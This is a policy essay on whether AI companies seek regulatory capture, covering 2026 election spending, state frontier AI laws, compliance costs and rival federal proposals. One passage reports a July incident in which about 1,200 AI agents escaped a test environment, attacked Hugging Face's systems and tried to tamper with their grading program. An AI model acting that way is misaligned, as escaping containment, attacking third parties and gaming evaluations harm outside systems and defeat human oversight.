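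Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest victory was over Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. It suffered its clearest defeat in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million there trying to keep the Republican senator Darline Graham in office, in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of AI laws in Colorado and California.

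The November results are limited evidence of this money's power. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, published days before the election, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Voters had also turned against data centres, and Democrats did well across the country. Candidates did not always side with their donors either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

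Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained to reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That is wrong about the elections, where the larger of the two networks, Public First, wanted stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic, an incumbent, had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political organisation had raised by September.

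This is the best evidence here for capture through stricter rules, but it is ambiguous, because a company might fund such a campaign whether it hoped to burden its rivals or sincerely feared its own technology. The split between Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also fits poorly with Stigler's theory that an industry seeks regulation for its common benefit. Views differed even within OpenAI, where Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many employees objected.

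Opponents of a federal bill have an advantage even when both sides spend the same amount. As NDTV Profit points out, a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and escape a presidential veto, so a determined opponent can stop or dilute it much more easily than its supporters can pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The two networks also disagree about whether a single federal system should override state AI laws. If Congress adopted a weak federal system at the industry's request, the result would match one of Carpenter and Moss's examples of capture by weaker rules.

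### Before and after there is a regulator

This evidence gives much stronger support to the fear that industry will weaken rules than to the fear that it will make them stricter. But it mostly shows that companies applied pressure, since none of these studies traces a rule from a company's request to the final text.

One possible case of regulatory capture is the White House accord of September 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised to regulate themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Self-regulation in place of law was one outcome the 2024 interviewees had feared. But calling the accord capture would require evidence that the government would otherwise have adopted something stricter and that the companies talked it out of doing so.

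Nearly all of this evidence also comes from a period when the main question was whether to have rules. Companies would want different things from an agency that approved models before release. A developer that had fought the law could ask for a quick review of its own model, a test based on procedures it already followed, or close scrutiny of a newcomer's unfamiliar design. None of the interviewees thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies to their advantage, but no such body existed in early 2024.

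Some interviewees expected this to change. One policy expert predicted that companies would compete to hire the people who wrote the first AI rules, and that movement between government and industry jobs might reach the scale seen in the defence sector, because an agency's interpretation of a single line of law could decide whether a company survived. Another compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry. These are forecasts by people who study the subject, like Olney's prediction about the railway commission. Two other interviewees did not think such job moves were a major problem at the time of the interviews.

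Lobbying has begun to shift from whether to regulate AI to how. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and PYMNTS reported the next month that federal rules on releasing new models had become one of the main subjects of lobbying. According to Infobae, OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying filing covers cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. The filing lists these topics but not what OpenAI asked for. Antitrust protection could let developers warn one another about a dangerous flaw, or it could help them coordinate against newcomers.

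To detect capture that takes the form of stricter rules, researchers would need drafts of the release rules and a record of what large and small developers had asked for. Once an agency was reviewing models, researchers could also compare how long incumbents and newcomers waited for a decision, as Stern did for medical devices.

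## Who the rules cover and what compliance costs

Several laws already specify which AI developers must comply, though nobody can yet compare how long an AI agency keeps incumbents and newcomers waiting for a decision. Compliance costs can drive out smaller rivals only if the rules apply to those rivals and the costs are significant relative to what they already spend on computing power.

### Five ways to draw the line

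California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same test. Their laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and impose the full duties only on developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The EU's top tier starts at a tenth of that computation and has no revenue test. Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law that combines the EU's compute threshold with a financial test.

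| Rule | Training computation | Financial test | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk tests; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
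| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| EU AI Act, top tier | Over 10²⁵, or designation by regulators | None | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report incidents; maintain security | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion a year | Test for four dangers; hire an outside evaluator; maintain security; publish risk reports | Rises with worldwide revenue and repeat violations |

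California's law treats smaller developers lightly even when their models exceed the threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation, they must publish a short notice with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties clause names only large developers, so a small developer that skipped its notice would face no fine under that clause.

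New York's amended law takes effect in January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York State Senate's text of the law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and exempts academic research at the state's universities. It also makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no such charge, and that New York's regulator may consider further reporting requirements. Compliance costs in New York could therefore rise without another vote in the legislature.

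Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first in any state to require yearly audits by an independent third party. In the engrossed bill, a late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and may not be paid based on the audit's result.

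A developer that complies with one of these laws has done most of the work needed to comply with the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three follow the same core template. Each law also provides a way for developers to satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists.

EU regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer may contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines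 for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

Anthropic's financial test covers somewhat different companies from the states' test. A research company that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would count as a small developer under the states' rules if it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's proposal would cover it in full once it spent $1 billion a year on AI research. A supermarket group that trained the same model would face the full duties in California because of its grocery sales, but it might have none under Anthropic's proposal, which counts only AI revenue and AI research spending. Of all these rules, only the EU's would apply to a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

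California's full duties probably apply to a small number of companies, perhaps a dozen at most. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that they would cover only two, xAI and OpenAI. It relies on a count by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed two xAI models and one OpenAI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and about 15 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Two companies is almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI can count a model only if it can estimate the training computation, which leading developers seldom disclose. Every company on Epoch AI's list is large.

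### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published an official estimate of what any of the three state laws costs a developer. California's legislative fiscal analyses estimate a bill's cost to state agencies. The nearest official figure comes from the US Commerce Department, which proposed in 2024 that companies report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on large computing clusters. The department expected this to take about 5,000 hours a year in total for no more than 15 companies, or roughly 330 hours each, which is two months of one person's time. The estimate assumed that companies would only answer questions about existing work, with no new tests or audits. The rule never took effect.

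European estimates are more detailed but concern a different kind of product. The European Commission paid consultants and the Brussels think tank CEPS for a study to inform its 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act. They estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system costing about €170,000, such as recruitment software, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A company with no quality-management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to run it.

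The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, gave a much larger figure the same year. It warned that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to use one high-risk system. Most of the difference comes from its assumption that the business has no quality-management system, and the CEPS researchers replied that many companies already have one.

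The same assumption matters a great deal for frontier models. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. For them the law adds little beyond deadlines and the risk of a fine, while a company without a framework would have to write one from scratch. This fits the former congressional staffer's suspicion, from the 2024 interviews, that large companies want the law to require whatever they already do. But in these three states, any company that has to catch up has at least $500 million in revenue. Hiring 20 full-time compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a company at that threshold.

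Audits could burden latecomers more than paperwork does, because there are few auditors. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the annual audits considered for SB 53 would not have been required until 2030, so that the "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow. The final law left audits optional. Illinois gives a company that newly qualifies as a large developer 90 days to hire an auditor. By then, established developers will have worked with the few competent firms for years, and a newcomer may have to pay whatever those firms ask. Anthropic's proposal has the same problem. It would require outside evaluation within six months of enactment, although Anthropic concedes that a mature market for evaluators does not yet exist. The company suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would help if the money arrived before the deadline.

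The regulator's own costs are a smaller problem. New York and Illinois divide them among the large developers "pro rata", which regulators could interpret as equal shares or as shares based on revenue. If an office cost $5 million a year and supervised five companies, equal shares would be $1 million each, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.004% for one with $25 billion in revenue. With shares based on revenue, every company would pay the same percentage.

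Fixed fines are just as uneven. OpenAI was earning more than $25 billion a year by March 2026, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 20 minutes of its revenue. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, the same fine equals most of a day's revenue. The EU caps its fines at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is a similar share of revenue for both companies. Amodei also wants penalties that scale with worldwide revenue, which would cost his own company far more than the state fines.

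### Computing power is the larger barrier at the frontier

The compute threshold is a rough test of wealth. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. SB 1047, California's vetoed predecessor to SB 53, paired 10²⁶ operations with a similar training cost of $100 million. Even a $10 million compliance bill would be about 7% of the cost of the cheapest run these state laws cover, and most developers making such a run for the first time would owe only the light duties.

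Computing power may be a lower barrier than it looks, however. Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman warn that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two can. Training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so the firm with the most customers can spread its training costs most thinly. Its users also supply data that improves its models and attracts more users. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the online companion to the *Minnesota Law Review*, disputes both the cost argument and the data argument.

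Their first argument is that the training cost should be judged relative to the size of the market. They cite a guess of about $1 billion for training GPT-5, against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. Their second argument is that imitation is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. A large cut in computation also makes a model only slightly worse. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, which led the field in 2023. By the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better model, V3, for a little over $5 million.

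They also doubt that user data gives the leaders much of an advantage. Developers now improve models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, so good problems matter more than a large customer base. The fall in prices is also inconsistent with a monopoly. OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its best public model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August.

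Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. The $5 million covers V3's final training run but not the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, but reply that others can now copy the method. The revenue comparison also leaves out research spending, and frontier developers were losing money overall. Their cost figures date from 2023 to 2025. Their essay deliberately excludes the markets for chips and cloud computing, which newcomers have to buy from and which they concede look more concentrated. Both hold positions connected with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, although it isn't obvious which way that would bias a paper about competition.

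If low-cost followers keep the leaders' prices down, then a rule does most to weaken competition and entrench the leaders when it covers the followers. A $10 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but would triple the cost of a $5 million one. So far, models like DeepSeek-V3 have fallen below the thresholds. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, puts V3's training at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states'.

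Requiring approval before release could be expensive even for the leading developers. Suppose a developer has borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest to train a model, and a regulator takes seven months to approve it, as drug reviewers did on average in the late 1950s. The interest alone would be about $58 million, several times the cost of the compliance staff, and rivals would have seven months to catch up. Anthropic's proposal would let an agency prohibit further releases by a developer that had broken the rules. It does not set a general waiting period, so any delay would depend mostly on how quickly the outside evaluators worked.

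### When more models cross a fixed threshold

Computing power keeps getting cheaper and training runs keep getting larger, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will cover more models each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶ (both 90% ranges). They also expect the number of models added to grow each year. A threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch only 14 to 16 new models a year.

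Many of those models will come from the same few companies. A developer needs only one safety framework however many models it releases, though each release needs its own documents. In the American states, the revenue test also keeps small developers out of the heavier tier, even if their models are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This protection will slowly weaken because the three laws, unlike Anthropic's figure, do not adjust the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. At 3% inflation a year, the threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years.

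Kumar and Manning's forecast is most worrying in the EU, because the EU has no revenue test to limit the effect. A start-up that trains an ordinary model in 2028 could fall into a tier that legislators designed for the most capable models of 2023. It could contest the classification, but it would have to pay for lawyers and technical evidence, which critics say small firms can't afford.

Fixed thresholds can also let dangerous models through. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. The EU can already designate a model for regulation even if it falls below the threshold. Anthropic suggests that a capability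 test may eventually have to replace the compute test. A capability test would be harder to apply before training, because developers can calculate how much computation they will use but often cannot predict what the model will be able to do.

A higher threshold would thus protect small developers but miss more efficient models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

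### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), users can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model or see who is using it. Whether a safety law effectively bans open-weight frontier models depends on which of the developer's duties continue after release.

| Duty | Where it applies | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
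|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and test results | State laws; Anthropic's proposal | Yes |
| Undergo an audit or outside evaluation | Illinois; Anthropic's proposal | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | All five | Only the incidents it learns about |
| Protect the weights from theft | All five | Until it publishes them |
| Restrict the use of a released model | Anthropic's proposal, in extreme cases | No, except on its own servers |

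The three state laws are surprisingly easy for open-weight developers to comply with. Their security provisions refer to "unreleased" weights, so they stop applying once a developer publishes the weights, which the laws allow. None of the laws requires a developer to be able to shut a model down. SB 1047 would have required this, but CSIS finds that later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York have all dropped the requirement. California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, so a developer that never learns of an incident on someone else's computer hasn't missed the deadline. This is fair to the developer, but it leaves the state with less information about the models that are hardest to control.

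A large open-weight developer still has to follow its own framework. If it has promised safeguards in that framework that users can remove in an afternoon, it may have to rewrite the promise or withhold the weights. California lets the developer change the framework as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Anthropic's proposal would be much harder to satisfy. An agency could act if an evaluator found that a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. A closed developer can respond by monitoring users, blocking accounts or strengthening a filter. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded, so it would have to show before release that the model was safe even without its safeguards. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the rule would restrict competitors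 that give theirs away. But the proposal also reflects a real difference in risk, because a dangerous model is worse if nobody can withdraw it. That difference justifies stricter testing before release only if the tests can tell dangerous models from harmless ones. Otherwise the rule would mostly remove the cheap followers that Goldstein and Salib's case for a competitive market depends on.

### Whether entrenchment is visible yet

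In early 2026, followers were still close behind the leading AI developers. Goldstein and Salib report that open-weight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), consistently release models that would have led the field six months earlier. If early rules had already entrenched the leaders, that lag should have lengthened and stayed long.

The six-month lag is a poor test of the laws because they have hardly begun to apply. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. New York's duties begin in January 2027 and Illinois's audits in 2028. Large chip purchases and American limits on chip exports to China also affect the lag, probably far more than any safety framework does.

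The followers are also unusual. Meta is an incumbent and can afford to comply with every duty in the table. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in China, and although New York's law applies to any model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is, American officials would struggle to inspect or fine a company with few assets in the United States. If American open-weight developers fell behind while Chinese ones kept up, that would be better evidence that rules were holding followers back, although differences in investment could produce the same pattern.

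A developer that catches up with the leaders on benchmarks can still fail to win customers, particularly if cautious customers prefer audited suppliers. Market shares would show this, as would the behaviour of developers near the $500 million threshold. If unusually many of them stopped growing just below it or sold to larger companies, the cost of the full duties would be the first explanation to check.

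## Companies that asked to be regulated, 2023 to 2026

The state laws are too new for market data to show whether they protect incumbents, but the political arguments over AI rules go back to 2023. Several times, a leading developer asked for rules on its own industry, and critics replied that it wanted to keep rivals out. The text of each proposal, which companies supported or opposed it, and what the developer did later are evidence about whether the critics were right.

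### OpenAI's request for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Days later he and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits. OpenAI led the field, so a licensing requirement would have been hardest on competitors trying to catch up.

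Other incumbents disagreed about licensing. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed it, while IBM and Google preferred to leave AI to existing agencies. Meta, which was about to give away the weights of Llama 2, had the most to lose from licensing. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Amodei (2023) had argued in Senate testimony that July for approaching the long-term dangers indirectly, by first dealing with more imminent ones that would "serve as practice".

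Two senators included a licence in a legislative outline that autumn, but Congress never passed it. OpenAI then moved away from the idea. By 2025 it was proposing that all federal requirements be voluntary (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*), and Altman told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted the licence as a barrier to entry, it would have had more reason to want one in 2025, when it had a much bigger business to protect. It seems more likely that OpenAI found strict rules easy to support while nobody was about to adopt them, although it may also have changed its mind about the danger.

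### SB 1047 and the duty to shut down

In 2024 California nearly passed a much stricter law than the ones it has now. SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more.

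The shutdown requirement alarmed open-weight developers, so Wiener amended it to cover only copies the developer controls. But developers still had to guard against harm from versions that other people had modified cheaply, which was a far heavier burden for Meta than for companies that keep their weights private.

Most incumbents opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned new agency and to let the state punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of policing their plans beforehand. He accepted much of this, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

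Amodei wrote in 2026 that he had been ambivalent about SB 1047 because he feared a rigid list of requirements. The amendments Anthropic requested fit that explanation, but a company that just wanted a weaker law would have requested much the same ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a test based on model size would miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. CSIS finds that across the states, up to June 2026, the strictest bills also failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law.

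### SB 53 and the "regulatory capture strategy"

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty and mainly required transparency. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, days before the final vote. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, no other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and OpenAI said it could "live with it", but only after the bill had passed.

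In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that he also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

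The second charge is hard to sustain. Anthropic was a late supporter of an effort led by a senator whose previous bill it had helped to soften, and state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, many about deepfakes and other present harms. SB 53 also leaves nearly every start-up alone, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave as a reason for backing simple rules with thresholds. A more careful critic could say that the law cost Anthropic almost nothing because the company already published a safety framework. That may explain why Anthropic was comfortable with the law, but it isn't evidence that any rival suffered.

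Anthropic had already faced criticism from two directions that summer, when Amodei opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that he would gain from reduced competition. Brennan and colleagues, who study the industry's power, expected companies like Anthropic to write a weak federal standard that would override stronger state laws. Congress dropped the plan, so neither prediction was tested until 2026.

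### A power to block, and a "DMV for AI"

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal went beyond publishing test results to letting a government act on them. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An outside evaluator would read their unredacted risk reports and publish a review. A government agency could then fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models on any of four grounds:

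- The developer had not completed the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

Anthropic presented several options for limiting the blocking power. One would require the agency to win a lawsuit before using it. Another would limit the agency to those four grounds, so that it could not act on its own opinion of the risk. The agency could also rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random, to prevent developers from choosing a lenient one.

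OpenAI published a rival plan the same month, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which builds on the state laws and on the voluntary tests that developers already do with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan requires a CAISI evaluation before release but gives CAISI no power to stop the release, and that a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. OpenAI was asking for weaker oversight than it had three years earlier, when it requested a revocable licence.

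In August Sacks attacked the whole approach in response to talk of an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. He said Amodei and Hassabis were behind the idea and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes at length his prediction that models would wait in line for testing, that approval would take years, as it does for aircraft and drugs, and that China would win. Amodei defended his approach on X, and Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

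Sacks is right about new aircraft, which can take five years or more to certify. With drugs, most of the time goes on clinical trials, and the FDA usually decides on a finished application within about a year. The queue he describes fits Amodei's comparison with aviation better than it fits Anthropic's text. Under that text, an outside evaluator reviews a report that each developer publishes every six months, and developers do not need approval before a release. A queue could still form if the agency punished developers whose evaluators had been rushed, because there are so few evaluators. But it would be short, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers.

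### The draft bill that leaked

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt. Developers might pay the evaluators' salaries.

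Under the bill described in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a model could be halted before anyone died, although the headline could suggest otherwise. The bill's figures describe the harm that a model threatens, and California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same numbers. The significant change from June is the word "imminent", which might exclude a model that was very likely to help someone build a weapon next year. Automated research is also no longer on the list of dangers.

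Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. The draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosing tests and reporting incidents but kept state liability law, and Cimino promised to rewrite the part on state law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic had always said Congress should override the states only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft did not provide one.

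This was close to what Brennan and colleagues had predicted in 2025. The government could so rarely use the blocking power in Anthropic's draft that the draft suggests the company isn't trying to burden its rivals with strict rules. It is better evidence of an attempt at capture through weaker rules. But companies also ask for less when they expect a hostile Congress, and Congress has not passed the bill.

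### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei made a more ambitious request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, writing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. Politicians had already made a similar request in a letter dated 4 September, in which they called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026).

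Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an accident at OpenAI in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

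He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with the government's help. They might limit the computation used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.
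3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Rival chief executives quickly agreed in general terms. Altman said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

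Governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold China back. At the end of September, six companies promised in the White House accord to regulate themselves.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and let the government block training or use when capabilities outran safeguards. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Some politicians wanted far more. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) quotes the Democratic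 congressman Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

### Whether the leaders can slow down alone

Sacks, by then the chair of a presidential council on science and technology, answered the first essay within a day. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He argued that their two companies were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked and did not need a new regulator, an antitrust exemption or evaluators for their competitors to do so. He said that if they made the slowdown conditional on their preferred rules, he would take that as proof that they wanted regulatory capture.

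The challenge is fair, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both partly met it. After the July accident, OpenAI paused some of its training, as well as work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

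But delays like these can't put off the danger for a year or two. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in September, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for a year and the followers kept up their pace, the followers would overtake them in the spring and pose the danger instead. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would pull ahead almost at once. Gan's model of a race between developers gives a similar result, because rivals slow only partly when one company holds back. The followers might slow as well, since some of them learn by copying the leaders' models, but nobody knows by how much.

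The same arithmetic weakens Amodei's defence. He wants regulation to cover every American frontier company, including those that would refuse to cooperate, and Anthropic's June thresholds would spare small developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that his rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle", which is wrong about any company below the thresholds. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* makes a related mistake when it complains that start-ups would not reach a threshold based on model size, since start-ups below the threshold don't need approval.

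Yet if followers can close a four-month gap, a long slowdown works only if the rules also cover each follower as it reaches the frontier. Amodei therefore wants to block chip exports to China and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Those measures would help Anthropic commercially whether or not they made anyone safer. The plan spares small companies while they stay small, but it can't work without holding back some of Anthropic's most dangerous competitors.

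### Antitrust relief

The second step needs the government because of American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, including bare agreements to restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, in which case a safety motive would probably not be a defense. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each chose its own pace. A law on research ventures protects them only in part.

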